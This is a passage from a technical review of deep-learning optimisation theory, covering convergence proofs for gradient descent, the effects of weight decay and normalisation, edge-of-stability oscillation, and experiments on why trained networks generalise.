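In their experiments, Mu and Klabjan replaced these constants with a tunable factor. They trained networks with hidden layers of 512 units on CIFAR-10 photographs, using minibatches. Training converged faster and more stably with steps scaled by their formula than with constant steps of comparable size. They also tested networks whose layers share weights, so adding layers did not add parameters. Convergence generally slowed with depth, which suggests that the dependence on L is real. They leave open whether the rate is the best possible for gradient descent.

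The two-layer network was the exception. Its loss fell quickly but then stayed above that of the deeper networks, and the norm of its weights kept growing over 1,000 passes through the data. Mu and Klabjan think the run was heading for a stationary point at infinity. This is consistent with their theorem, which shows that the gradient becomes small but not that the weights converge.

If the weights stay within a fixed radius, a constant step size improves the rate to 1/T. Weight decay keeps them within a radius of order 1/√λ, but the curvature bound then requires a step size of order λ^(L−1) or smaller. Ignoring constants, the resulting bound of 1/(λ^(L−1)T) is smaller than 1/T^(1/L) only after λ^(−L) steps, which is 10¹⁶ steps for four layers and λ = 10⁻⁴. The penalty ensures convergence, but these bounds do not show that it makes convergence fast.

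### Transformers and the size of one layer

*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) covers a much wider range of architectures. The network is a chain of blocks that each add a correction to their input, followed by an output block. The blocks can contain fully connected layers, convolutions, attention and normalisation, as long as every part is analytic. These networks include transformers that normalise the input of each block, the common design for language models. Training uses squared error, full batches, a fixed step size and no penalty.

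For almost every start and almost every set of inputs, gradient descent reaches a region where the gradient norm is at most a chosen ε. Until then, the loss satisfies

ℒ(θ_k) ≤ ∏_{s<k} (1 − η(1 − ηβ/2) · 2μ_s/N) ℒ(θ_0),

where β bounds the curvature along the run and μ_s is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel G at step s. A positive μ_s means that the gradient cannot vanish while the network still makes errors, because ‖∇ℒ‖² ≥ (2μ_s/N)ℒ.

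The proof for very wide networks keeps this eigenvalue above a fixed number by keeping the weights near their starting values. Wang lets the weights move and proves only that the eigenvalue stays positive. The determinant of G is an analytic function, so finding one case where it is nonzero proves that it is zero only on a set of zero volume. Wang ensures that the training run avoids this set by excluding finitely many step sizes and allowing a tiny rescaling of the blocks.

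This part of Wang's proof assumes that one block before the output has more than Nd parameters, where N is the number of examples and d the dimension of the inputs and outputs. The derivatives of all Nd outputs with respect to those parameters must also be linearly independent for some choice of hidden inputs. Wang verifies that a hidden width above Nd is sufficient for particular architectures, including the last fully connected block of a transformer. Mu and Klabjan call the requirement highly unrealistic, but they describe it as a layer wider than Nd, which is a stronger condition than Wang assumes.

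For data the size of MNIST, with 60,000 examples of dimension 784, Nd is about 47 million. A block with one hidden layer has more than 47 million parameters once that layer has about 30,000 units, but Wang's sufficient condition requires 47 million units. Wang acknowledges that the width bound may not be sharp, and the independence proof for fully connected blocks uses the outputs of only N hidden units, so a width of about 60,000 may be enough. Even 60,000 units is wide for one layer on such a dataset, though the other layers can be narrow.

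Reaching a small gradient does not actually depend on the large block. As long as the gradient norm exceeds ε and the steps are small enough for descent, the distance travelled is at most

Σ η‖∇ℒ‖ ≤ (1/ε) Σ η‖∇ℒ‖² ≤ 2ℒ(θ_0)/ε.

The run therefore stays in a ball where the curvature is bounded, and the elementary argument applies to any smooth network without a penalty. With a starting loss of 1 and ε = 0.01, the radius is 200. A smaller ε requires a larger ball and usually smaller steps. The large block adds the link between the gradient and the loss.

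That link is too weak to guarantee a perfect fit, because the μ_s can shrink towards zero. If the factors in the product were 1 − ½, 1 − ¼, 1 − ⅛ and so on, the loss would fall at every step but never below about 29 per cent of its starting value. Wang also proves that every stationary point outside a set of zero volume is a global minimum. That set can still contain a local minimum that is not global, because a single point has zero volume, and gradient descent can converge to such a point from everywhere in a region around it. Wang therefore does not claim that gradient descent reaches a global minimum.

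The theorem does improve on the kernel theory in one practical respect. The permitted step size need not shrink as the widest layer grows, because it depends on the depth and on the smaller dimension of each weight matrix. This assumes standard random initialisation and several conditions on how the loss and architecture scale.

### Weight decay and solutions that fit

Wang and colleagues extended this framework to weight decay. Their first theorem shows that the regularised objective keeps falling while the weights remain outside a ball of radius 2ε/λ around zero, where ε is again a threshold for the gradient norm of the training loss. But the objective could fall merely because the weights shrink, without improving the fit. Their second theorem therefore adds an assumption about where the solutions with zero training loss lie. Under this assumption, the run comes within one maximum step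 length of such a solution at step K_1 and remains that close until some step K_2. Between these steps, the training loss is of order η² and its gradient is of order η.

The added assumption is that a set of zero-loss solutions separates the starting weights from the small ball around zero. Every path between them must then cross the set, and gradient descent cannot get past it without coming close. A set needs dimension at least P − 1 to divide a ball in P dimensions. In three dimensions, for example, a sheet can divide a ball in two, but a thread cannot, because a path can go around it.

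Zero-loss solutions rarely form such a large set. Fitting N examples with d outputs each imposes Nd equations on the P weights. By Sard's theorem, for fixed inputs and almost every choice of labels, the zero-loss set is either empty or a smooth surface of dimension P − Nd. With a million weights and 1,000 examples with one output each, that dimension is 999,000, short of the 999,999 needed. The assumption therefore fails for almost all labels when there are two or more numbers to fit. If the labels contain Gaussian noise, which Wang and colleagues allow in their analysis of test error, it fails with probability one.

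Some of the equations can be redundant in special cases. A network that computes w_2w_1x fits any number of noiseless examples of y = x under the single condition w_1w_2 = 1, and this curve divides the plane of weights. But such a network is too limited to meet the size condition when there are several examples, and almost any change to the labels, however small, removes the redundancy.

Another condition prevents the run from staying near the solutions it passes. Wang and colleagues assume that, inside the region containing the run and wherever ‖∇ℒ‖ > ε,

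∇ℒ(θ)·θ ≥ −ρ‖∇ℒ(θ)‖², with λ < 1/(2ρ).

At a stationary point of the regularised objective, ∇ℒ = −λθ. If θ ≠ 0, substituting this gives ρ ≥ 1/λ, which contradicts the upper limit on λ. Any stationary point in the region must therefore have ‖∇ℒ‖ ≤ ε, and so ‖θ‖ ≤ ε/λ. The zero-loss solutions in the theorem all have norms above 2ε/λ. So if the run converges within the region, its limit has less than half the norm of any solution in the separating set.

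The theorem's decay bound also implies that the run cannot stay near the separating set indefinitely. K_2 must be finite for every ε > 0, although Wang and colleagues formally allow it to be infinite. The regularised objective shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step until K_2, so if K_2 were infinite, the weights would shrink to zero, but near the separating set their norm is at least 2ε/λ. The theorem shows that the run passes near a solution, possibly slowly, but not that it converges there. Wang and colleagues' explanation of late generalisation requires this passage to last long enough.

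A one-weight example shows how strong the penalty has to be. Suppose the network outputs w² for its only input and the target is 1, so that ℒ = ½(1 − w²)². If we ignore the size condition and start from w > 1, so that the solution w = 1 lies between the starting point and zero, the remaining conditions can hold together only if λ exceeds about 1.54. At λ = 1.6, the network's output at the minimum of the regularised objective is 0.2 instead of 1, and for λ ≥ 2 it is zero. The theorem therefore doesn't cover this example when the penalty is weak enough to leave a good fit.

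For small λ, a simpler argument shows that the training loss stays low once it is low. Suppose the training loss is δ when the weights have norm R. If the steps are small enough that the regularised objective never increases, the training loss stays at or below δ + λR²/2 from then on. For λ = 10⁻⁴ and R = 10, the second term is only 0.005. It is harder to prove that the run reaches a low loss in the first place.

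### Low training loss and neural collapse

Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*, proved this for a class of deep classifiers, together with a result about what the network learns. *Neural collapse* is a pattern that Papyan and co-authors reported in 2020 in the last hidden layer of trained classifiers. It has three parts:

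- The outputs of the last hidden layer become identical for all training examples of a class.
- The average outputs for the different classes form a symmetric arrangement, such as mutually perpendicular vectors.
- Each of these averages lines up with the output layer's weights for its class.

Much of the earlier theory treated the last hidden layer's outputs as free variables, as if the preceding layers could produce anything. Jacot and colleagues instead train all the layers by gradient descent on squared error with weight decay. The network ends in at least two linear layers. Its first layer needs at least N units, where N is the number of training examples, and the widths may not increase from the second layer on. MNIST would require 60,000 units in the first layer, whereas the early kernel proof required N⁶.

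The proof that each class collapses to a point uses both a low training loss and *balance* between neighbouring linear layers, which means that W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} is close to W_lW_lᵀ.

1. If the network fits the labels, its outputs for two examples of the same class are nearly equal. The difference between their last hidden outputs must then lie almost entirely in directions that the output layer ignores.
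2. If the last two layers are balanced, the second-to-last layer produces almost nothing in the directions that the last layer ignores. The difference between the two hidden outputs must therefore be close to zero.

Weight decay balances adjacent layers. Under gradient flow, the difference W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} − W_lW_lᵀ shrinks by the factor e^(−2λt), as w_1² − w_2² does in the two-weight network. At λ = 0.001, reducing an imbalance from 10 to 0.01 takes about 3,500 units of time. The network has to keep fitting the data throughout this long second phase, and the bound δ + λR²/2 shows why it can when λ is small.

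The other two parts of neural collapse need the linear layers to treat the classes about equally. Let κ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero singular value of the product of the linear layers. If the h linear layers are balanced, each has a ratio of about κ^(1/h). For κ = 100, that is 10 with two linear layers and about 1.6 with ten, so adding linear layers brings the class averages closer to perpendicular. Jacot and colleagues bound κ for solutions close to the global minimum of the regularised objective, and for solutions that nearly interpolate and remain stable at large step sizes. Their convergence theorem alone does not ensure either condition. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR with fully connected and residual networks, the final linear layers were balanced at the end of training, and the class averages were closer to perpendicular in networks with more linear layers.

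The activation must be smooth, with a slope between some γ > 0 and 1 everywhere, as in a smoothed ReLU that keeps a slight slope for negative inputs. The main restriction is on the starting weights. The second layer must start small, and the others must start large enough to satisfy an inequality that becomes harder to meet with depth. Each additional layer multiplies one side of the inequality by √(2/γ) and the other by roughly the smallest singular value of that layer's starting weights. For γ = 0.1, that singular value has to be about 4.5 to offset the factor of √(2/γ), but the smallest singular value of a square matrix under standard random initialisation is close to zero. Jacot and colleagues expect similar results to hold with less width and for ReLU networks, but have not proved them.

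## Why training in practice often does not settle at a minimum

The convergence theorems for small steps describe runs in which the objective never rises and the gradient tends to zero. Practitioners take larger steps, use random batches and normalisation layers, and stop when the training budget runs out. Any of these can prevent the weights from settling at a minimum. Normalisation can also leave the regularised objective without a minimum.

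### Normalised layers have no stationary point

Batch normalisation, a standard component of image networks, takes each neuron's summed input, subtracts its average over the batch and divides by its standard deviation. Doubling the weights that enter the neuron doubles the summed input, the average and the standard deviation, so the result stays the same. If this holds for every trained layer, the loss is *scale-invariant*, meaning that ℒ(cθ) = ℒ(θ) for every c > 0. Li, Lyu and Arora, in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (2020), made the loss fully scale-invariant by not training the output layer or the normalisation layers' own constants.

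Differentiating ℒ(cθ) = ℒ(θ) with respect to c at c = 1 gives

θ·∇ℒ(θ) = 0,

so the loss gradient is always perpendicular to the weights. At a stationary point of the regularised objective, ∇ℒ(θ) = −λθ. Taking the product of both sides with θ gives 0 = −λ‖θ‖², so θ must be zero, where the loss of a normalised network is not even defined. The loss gradient pushes the weights sideways and the penalty pulls them inwards, so the two cannot cancel. Shrinking the weights always lowers the objective without changing a single prediction.

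Most networks also train the output layer, which is not scale-invariant. But the same argument works for one layer at a time. If rescaling the weights w of a single layer leaves the loss unchanged, then w·∇_wℒ = 0, and a stationary point requires w = 0. One normalised layer under weight decay is therefore enough to rule out ordinary stationary points. (Real implementations add a small constant before dividing, which breaks the invariance for small weights and can create stationary points there.)

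In a fully scale-invariant network, every function the network can compute can be represented by weights of arbitrarily small norm, so the weight decay penalty cannot distinguish between them. This is a problem for the view that weight decay selects a simple function. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) recounts Van Laarhoven's 2017 argument that weight decay in such networks controls the learning rate and has no regularising effect.

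### Weight decay as a control on the step size

Let g be the gradient of a scale-invariant loss at the rescaled weights θ/‖θ‖, which have norm 1. Doubling the weights halves the gradient, so the gradient at θ has norm ‖g‖/‖θ‖. We can then derive the norm of the weights in three steps.

1. Because the gradient is perpendicular to the weights, Pythagoras' theorem gives the squared norm after one step as (1 − ηλ)²‖θ‖² + η²‖g‖²/‖θ‖². The decay shortens the weights and the gradient lengthens them.
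2. The two effects balance when 2ηλ‖θ‖² = η²‖g‖²/‖θ‖², ignoring a term in (ηλ)². The equilibrium norm therefore satisfies

‖θ‖⁴ = η‖g‖²/(2λ).

3. Only the direction of the weights affects the predictions, and each step turns it by about η‖g‖/‖θ‖². The *effective step size* is thus η/‖θ‖². At equilibrium the angle per step is √(2ηλ).

With random batches, ‖g‖² is an average over batches and includes the gradient noise. In the continuous-time version that Li, Lyu and Arora analysed, the noise variance replaces ‖g‖² entirely.

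For η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and ‖g‖ = 1, the equilibrium norm is about 3.2, and the direction turns by 0.01 radians, or 0.6 degrees, at every step. *Spherical Motion Dynamics* (2020) points out that this angle does not depend on the size of the gradient. If the gradient becomes smaller, the weights shrink until each step turns them as far as before. This adjustment is fairly slow, since the gap between ‖θ‖⁴ and its equilibrium value closes at a rate of 4ηλ. Here, closing 63 per cent of the gap takes about 5,000 steps.

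*Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) describes a 2020 result of Li and Arora that also helps explain why such a run does not settle. On scale-invariant weights, training with weight decay is equivalent to training without it at an exponentially growing learning rate. For plain SGD, the equivalent rate grows by a factor of (1 − ηλ)⁻² per step, so with the values above it doubles about every 7,000 steps.

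Full batches do not solve the problem. Li, Lyu and Arora give the example

ℒ(x, y) = x²/(x² + y²),

which is zero wherever x = 0 and y ≠ 0. Near such a point, the curvature along x is 2/y². Suppose η = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and y starts at 1. The decay shrinks y by 1 per cent per step, and after about 115 steps y is below 0.32, where the curvature exceeds the stability limit. Any remaining error in x then starts to grow. The path becomes chaotic, although gradient flow on the same objective steadily reduces |x/y|. Li, Lyu and Arora saw the same instability in deep normalised networks on small datasets, whose loss swung between zero and high values.

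Other work points to the shrinking weight norm as the cause. In 2022, Kodryan and co-authors trained scale-invariant networks with the norm held fixed and found that runs could converge, wander chaotically or diverge, depending on the effective step size. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) attributes sudden spikes in the loss to the combination of normalisation and weight decay, and reports that the decay shrank two scale-invariant layers much more than the output layer.

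Although the weights keep moving, the network's behaviour can become statistically steady. Li, Lyu and Arora trained a four-layer network on MNIST with three schedules, 500 times each. All three schedules had the same product ηλ from the 81st pass through the data onwards, and their average training and test errors then became nearly identical. On CIFAR-10, a residual network trained with five random schedules for 500 passes reached the same accuracy once the settings matched. Li, Lyu and Arora conjecture that after a number of steps of order 1/(ηλ), the distribution of predictions depends only on ηλ, unless training starts from a pathological point such as a network whose neurons are all inactive.

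The weights themselves lose the influence of their earlier values much more slowly. In the same paper, the distance between the weights at two times kept increasing with the time between them, which would not happen if they were moving around a single minimum. These results support the view that the training procedure selects the solution, but they suggest that the step size and the decay matter more than the early path.

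### Oscillation at the edge of stability

Unnormalised networks can also fail to settle, even with full batches and no penalty. Cohen and colleagues found that, at the edge of stability, the loss goes up and down from step to step but still falls over longer periods. The rise in sharpness that leads there is called *progressive sharpening*. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) shows a typical run, a transformer trained on CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01. The sharpness reached the limit of 200 at around step 2,900. The weights then oscillated more and more widely along the steepest direction, and the loss rose. On a quadratic function they would have diverged, but here the sharpness suddenly dropped below 200, the oscillation shrank, and the cycle repeated.

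Damian, Nichani and Lee, in *Self-Stabilization* (2022), traced the drop to a term that the quadratic approximation leaves out. Let u be the steepest direction, S the sharpness and x the current displacement along u from the middle of the oscillation. The gradient at the displaced point is

∇ℒ(θ + xu) ≈ ∇ℒ(θ) + xSu + ½x²∇S(θ).

The second term drives the oscillation and averages to zero, because x is positive about as often as negative. The third term does not average to zero, because x² is never negative. It adds a gradient descent step of size ½ηx² on the sharpness. The oscillation therefore moves the weights along a valley towards lower curvature, as label noise does.

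The exact oscillation is hard to analyse, especially when several eigenvalues have reached the limit. Cohen, Damian and colleagues therefore describe only the averaged path, which they call the *central flow*. With one eigenvalue at the limit it is

dθ/dt = −η(∇ℒ + ½σ²∇S),  σ² = −2∇S·∇ℒ/‖∇S‖²,

where σ² is the average of x². They obtained σ² by asking how strong the oscillation must be to hold the sharpness at exactly 2/η when the loss gradient would otherwise raise it. Substituting σ² into the flow removes the part of the loss gradient that points along ∇S. The averaged path therefore descends only in directions that leave the sharpness unchanged. Along that path the loss never rises. The measured loss is higher by about σ²/η because of the oscillation.

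Consider a small example in which a is the curvature across a valley and b the position across it:

ℒ(a, b) = ½ab² − 0.02a.

The slope along the valley floor pushes a upwards. With η = 0.1, a rises to about 20 and stays near there, because b then oscillates with an average square of 0.04. This oscillation pushes a downwards with strength ½ × 0.04 = 0.02, which cancels the slope. It also adds about 0.4 to the loss. Training could still improve any other weight that did not affect the curvature.

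This run oscillates around a point that is not a stationary point of the loss. In general, the central flow can stop wherever ∇ℒ is parallel to ∇S, even if neither is zero. A run that fits the data perfectly can still settle, because ∇ℒ = 0 makes σ² zero.

In experiments by Cohen, Damian and colleagues, gradient descent stayed close to the central flow over long runs on several architectures, while gradient flow took a different path. This is strong evidence for the averaging argument, which has no rigorous proof. However, the argument applies only to full-batch training, and progressive sharpening still has no theoretical explanation.

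### What weight decay does at the edge

With weight decay, the sharpness of the training loss should level off at 2/η − λ. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* using full-batch gradient descent on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. In both convolutional and fully connected networks, weight decay slowed progressive sharpening and delayed the edge of stability. In the convolutional networks, it also damped the oscillations in sharpness, but the sharpness still reached about the expected level.

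The fully connected networks behaved differently. In a two-layer network with 200 hidden ReLU neurons, η = 0.02 and λ = 0.02, the sharpness should have levelled off at 99.98. Instead, it stopped rising at about 80, around step 7,000. Runs from six random starts agreed closely. The effect appeared only above a critical decay strength, and increasing the decay further lowered the sharpness at which the network levelled off.

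The explanation of Saether and colleagues is that weight decay can reduce sharpness directly, by moving the weights towards zero. Let A = −∇ℒ·∇S be the rate at which the loss gradient raises the sharpness, per unit of step size. The decay lowers it at the rate λθ·∇S. Repeating the central-flow calculation with this extra term gives

σ² = 2(A − λθ·∇S)/‖∇S‖²,

which matches their formula apart from a tiny term in λ². When λθ·∇S exceeds A, the right side is negative, so no oscillation is needed to hold the sharpness down and it stops rising before the usual limit. In their measurements, the fully connected networks crossed this threshold during progressive sharpening and the convolutional ones did not. They leave the reason for the difference open.

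A rough calculation shows that the effect is large enough. In a two-layer ReLU network that nearly fits its data, shrinking all the weights by 1 per cent lowers the sharpness by about 2 per cent. With η = λ = 0.02 and a sharpness of 80, weight decay lowers the sharpness by about 0.064 per step. The network started at a sharpness of about 10 and took 7,000 steps to reach 80, an average net rise of only 0.01 per step.

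The account is less convincing about what happens next. At a sharpness of 80, each step should multiply an error along the steepest direction by about −0.6, so oscillations should die out within a few steps. But the loss kept rising on some steps and falling on others. Saether and colleagues take this as a sign that training can be at the edge of stability even when the sharpness seems low enough for stable training. Another possible cause is the ReLU's sudden change of slope, which the quadratic approximation ignores. They also tested only small networks, because measuring the sharpness and its gradient takes a lot of computation.

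### A steady loss with moving weights

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) looked for convergence at a larger scale in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*. They trained ResNet-101, a 101-layer residual network, on ImageNet, starting at a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten every 30 passes through the data. In each period of constant learning rate, the training loss levelled off, but the norm of its full gradient stayed roughly the same.

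They then tested some simple explanations. One was that the runs were too short, so they trained for 300 passes at a constant learning rate of 0.01. The loss did not clearly improve after about 50 passes, and the gradient norm did not fall. Another was that the ReLU's kinks were responsible, but a Transformer-XL language model with smooth activations behaved the same way. The third was estimation error, since estimates from a small sample of images overstate the gradient norm. In one check, the estimate fell from 2.68 to 0.70 as the sample grew, and then levelled off well above zero.

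The regularisation penalty does not explain these measurements. They concern the unregularised loss, whose gradient need not be zero at a minimum of the regularised objective, but for λ = 10⁻⁴ the penalty could balance a gradient norm of 0.7 only if the weights had a norm of 7,000. In a network with about 45 million weights, the typical weight would then have to be about 1, far larger than usual. ResNet-101 also contains batch normalisation, and in a normalised layer the gradients of the loss and the penalty cannot balance at all.

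CIFAR-10 was an exception, where a residual network fitted the training set and the gradient norm went to zero. With cross-entropy loss and bounded weights, the gradient must go to zero if the loss does. The failure to converge that Zhang and colleagues observed is therefore clearest for networks that cannot fit all their data at the step sizes used.

Their explanation replaces a final point with an *invariant measure*, a probability distribution over weights that one training step leaves unchanged. If the weights follow such a distribution, the average loss stays the same even though they move at every step. They illustrate this with gradient descent on 100 sin θ_1 sin θ_2, whose curvature never exceeds 100. The run converges at η = 0.01, but at η = 0.04, above the limit of 0.02, it ends up cycling through a few points, so its average loss is steady although its gradient never vanishes.

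Invariance also gives a link to the edge of stability. If a step along the batch gradient v leaves the average loss unchanged, expanding the loss to second order gives

E‖∇ℒ‖² = (η/2) E[vᵀHv],

where H is the Hessian and E the average over the distribution. With full batches, v = ∇ℒ, and the average curvature along the gradient, weighted by the squared gradient norm, must be 2/η. Zhang and colleagues derive a similar relation and describe it as heuristic.

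Their theorems are much weaker than this picture. They show that the expected change in loss per step, averaged over n steps, is of order 1/√n. But this average must vanish as n grows for any bounded loss, because it is the total change divided by n. The theorems do not show how low the loss is, and the average loss need not approach a limit.

For unnormalised networks with three or more layers, the theorem also requires starting weights so small that weight decay shrinks the largest layer at least as strongly as the data loss can grow it. Strictly inside this range, every layer shrinks towards zero, so the theorem covers only runs that learn nothing. The version for batch normalisation avoids this problem because it limits only the scale constant of the last normalisation layer, and that limit is very loose.

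A network can have many invariant measures, so this account alone does not determine which distribution a run reaches. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) therefore studies the function the network computes rather than its weights. Some properties of that function can converge in distribution from any starting point even when the weights do not, much as the error rates did in the experiments of Li, Lyu and Arora.

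### What a decaying step size changes

Practitioners usually lower the step size during training, which reduces the movement but does not always bring the weights to a minimum. Bach explains that near the minimum of a quadratic function, the effect of SGD's starting point fades, but the weights keep bouncing, as in the label-noise example. If the gradient noise in one direction has variance s², the bouncing adds about ηs²/4 to the loss, where η is the step size. Dividing η by ten removes nine tenths of this excess, which is one reason the training loss often drops sharply when the step size is lowered. On functions that are not quadratic, the average position is also off the minimum by a distance proportional to η.

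Training converges to the minimum in this setting only if the step sizes shrink towards zero but their sum grows without limit, as it does when they are proportional to 1/t. Practical schedules end after a fixed number of steps. If each pass uses half the step size of the last, the total remaining movement is at most about twice that of the first such pass, even if the gradient never shrinks. The weights stop moving because the steps have become tiny, which is not evidence that they have reached a stationary point.

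Smaller steps also change the region the run moves in. Halving η doubles the sharpness limit 2/η, so the sharpness can rise further. In the ImageNet experiments, runs with smaller constant learning rates had larger gradient norms and more gradient noise. Zhang and colleagues proved that switching to a sufficiently smaller step lowers the average loss, but their proof covers only the first step after the change. It also assumes a smooth network whose weights follow an invariant distribution not confined to stationary points.

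In a scale-invariant network, lowering the learning rate η reduces the effective step size, but part of that reduction is temporary. Dividing η by ten immediately divides the effective step size by ten. The weights then shrink, which raises the effective step size until it is only √10, or about 3.2, times smaller than before. Li and colleagues use this to explain why error often slowly rises again after a drop in the learning rate. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.0005, the adjustment takes about 50,000 steps, so a run that stops soon after the drop avoids most of it. They propose ending training with a lower learning rate and no weight decay, which removes the obstacle to convergence and lets the network approach zero loss.

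### One pass over the data

Developers train large language models mostly on text that they use only once or a few times. In a strict single pass, every batch is new, so its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss over the data distribution. SGD then descends the test loss directly, apart from noise. Training never returns to earlier examples to finish fitting them, and the model does not interpolate the training set.

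Such runs stop before convergence mainly because the computation needed for more steps is often better used to train a larger model. With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can train a small model for many steps or a larger one for fewer. Beyond some point, the small model improves so slowly that the larger one reaches a lower loss, even though the larger model's loss is still falling when training ends.

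The last part of the descent takes so long because the loss curves very little in some directions. On a quadratic function, along a direction with a millionth of the largest curvature, each step removes at most two millionths of the remaining error, even at the largest stable step size. After 100,000 steps, 82 per cent of the error is left. Adam reduces this problem by rescaling each weight's step separately, but does not remove it when the slow directions combine many weights.

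A longer run at a constant step size would not settle either. Text is partly unpredictable, so even the best possible model makes errors on individual words, and the gradient from each batch is nonzero even at the minimum of the expected loss.

For these models, the useful questions are how far the expected loss has fallen after a given number of steps and what the model has learned by then, not which minimum training reaches. Spurious minima matter only if they slow the run down, and theories about which perfect fit training selects do not apply directly. Weight decay still has an effect, but it acts over about 1/(ηλ) steps. With a constant learning rate of η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1 in AdamW, that is about 33,000 steps. Decay alone would shrink the weights to 91 per cent of their starting values after 3,000 steps and to 5 per cent after 100,000, so its influence depends heavily on the length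 of the run.

Minima become relevant again when developers fine-tune a language model for many passes over a small dataset, because the model can then fit every example.

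## Experiments on what makes a solution generalise

Each of the four views credits a different ingredient for low test error, so experimenters can change one ingredient at a time and see whether the error rises. The views lead to different expectations:

| View | Without weight decay | Without batch noise | From deliberately bad starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad minima are rare | Training loss stays low | Training loss stays low | Training loss stays low |
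| Weight decay selects a simple solution | Test error rises | Little change | Test error recovers if the decay has time to act |
| The training path selects the solution | Little change | Test error rises unless something replaces the noise | Test error rises |
| Most solutions that fit generalise | Little change | Little change | Unclear, since the start is not a random draw |

The first view concerns only the objective. It implies a low test error only if we also assume that all solutions with a low training loss predict about equally well.

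### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested that assumption by giving every training image a random label and leaving all the training settings unchanged. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, a small version of the Inception image network still reached 100 per cent training accuracy. Its test accuracy was 9.8 per cent, about the same as guessing. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95 per cent of the random labels. Training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels.

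SGD can therefore reach a very low training loss even when there is no pattern to learn. This agrees with the first view's account of optimisation, but it means that easy optimisation cannot explain good predictions. It also implies that a network can fit true labels and still generalise badly. A network that can fit any labels can fit true labels on half the images and random labels on the other half. If only the first half is the training set, this network fits the training set perfectly but predicts the true labels of the second half no better than chance. The experiment does not measure how much volume such fits occupy, so it leaves the fourth view open.

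More recently, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) compared the inner layers of networks trained on true and random labels, using a fully connected, a convolutional and a recurrent network. These layers had low rank with true labels and much higher rank with random labels. Neighbouring layers also aligned with each other when the labels were true, even without weight decay. With random labels, they aligned only at first. Some of the structure that theorists attribute to weight decay therefore appears without it, which favours the third view, although the data clearly matter too.

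### Weight decay on and off

Zhang and colleagues also trained on the true labels with and without weight decay. The test accuracies, without dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training), were:

| Network and data | With weight decay | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10, random crops | 89.1% | 89.3% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10, no crops | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10, random crops | 81.2% | 79.7% |
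| AlexNet, CIFAR-10, no crops | 77.4% | 76.1% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 53.4% | 52.4% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet, no augmentation | 67.2% | 59.8% |

On CIFAR-10, weight decay changed accuracy by less than two percentage points, and in one case it made the network slightly worse. The effect on ImageNet was much larger, at 7.4 points, but the network without any regularisation was still right 59.8 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. Most of what the networks learned therefore did not depend on the penalty, which is strong evidence against the claim that weight decay is the main reason networks generalise.

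Weight decay was not enough to prevent memorisation either. With it, the small Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted random labels on CIFAR-10 perfectly, although AlexNet did not converge.

The CIFAR-10 results may understate the effect, because Zhang and colleagues lowered the learning rate by 5 per cent after every pass through the data. However long such a run lasts, its steps add up to at most 1/0.05 = 20 passes at the initial rate. Weight decay takes on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps to act, so it had little time to change the solution.

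Experiments on the MNIST digits give another reason to doubt that a small norm is what makes a solution generalise. The smallest-norm fit from a kernel method had a test error of 1.2 per cent and a norm of about 220. Preprocessing the images with a wavelet transform lowered the error to 0.6 per cent but raised the norm to about 390. The norm can rank solutions that use the same features, but it is not a reliable guide when the features change.

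### Starting from a bad fit

Random starting weights might hide the importance of regularisation, because they may already lead to good solutions. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, therefore constructed bad starting weights in two steps:

1. Make several copies of every training image, blank out a random set of pixels in each copy and give each copy a random label.
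2. Train the network on these copies with plain SGD until it fits them.

They then trained on the original images with the true labels. Constructing the start requires no knowledge of the true labels, so it does not simply place the network at a known bad solution. For ResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers, the test accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

| Training on the true labels | Random start | Bad start |
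|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With weight decay and augmentation | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

In every row, the network fitted at least 99.99 per cent of the training labels. Plain SGD reached 44 per cent test error from the bad start, so its implicit bias was too weak to overcome it. Adding weight decay reduced the gap in test error between the two starts from 29 percentage points to about 4, though results from the bad start varied considerably between runs. The gap disappeared when all three aids were used.

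Weight decay can counter a bad start by erasing the starting weights, even if it does not find the solution of smallest norm. Liu and colleagues used η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005 for the first 150 passes, about 58,600 steps. Decay alone would shrink the starting weights to e^(−2.9), or about 5 per cent of their original size. The weights at that point come mostly from gradients computed with the true labels. The bad start still has some influence because the early gradients depend on it.

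Liu and colleagues also measured how far the weights moved from the bad start, as a multiple of their final norm. The distance was only 0.2 with plain SGD but 12.4 with all three aids, which they interpret as an escape to a distant region. However, by the triangle inequality, a distance of 12.4 means that the norm of the starting weights was at least 11.4 times the final norm. Much of the movement could therefore be shrinkage, which on its own hardly changes the predictions of a network with batch normalisation. The test accuracy is better evidence for an escape.

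Momentum adds no penalty, yet on its own it removed nearly all of the gap, which complicates the case for explicit regularisation. With the usual coefficient of 0.9, a steady gradient eventually moves the weights ten times as far per step, so adding momentum also raised the effective learning rate, which supports the third view. The experiment as a whole shows that the initial weights can determine the solution, and that either a penalty or a change in the training dynamics can override their effect. It is weak evidence against the fourth view, since ordinary training does not begin at weights that fit random labels.

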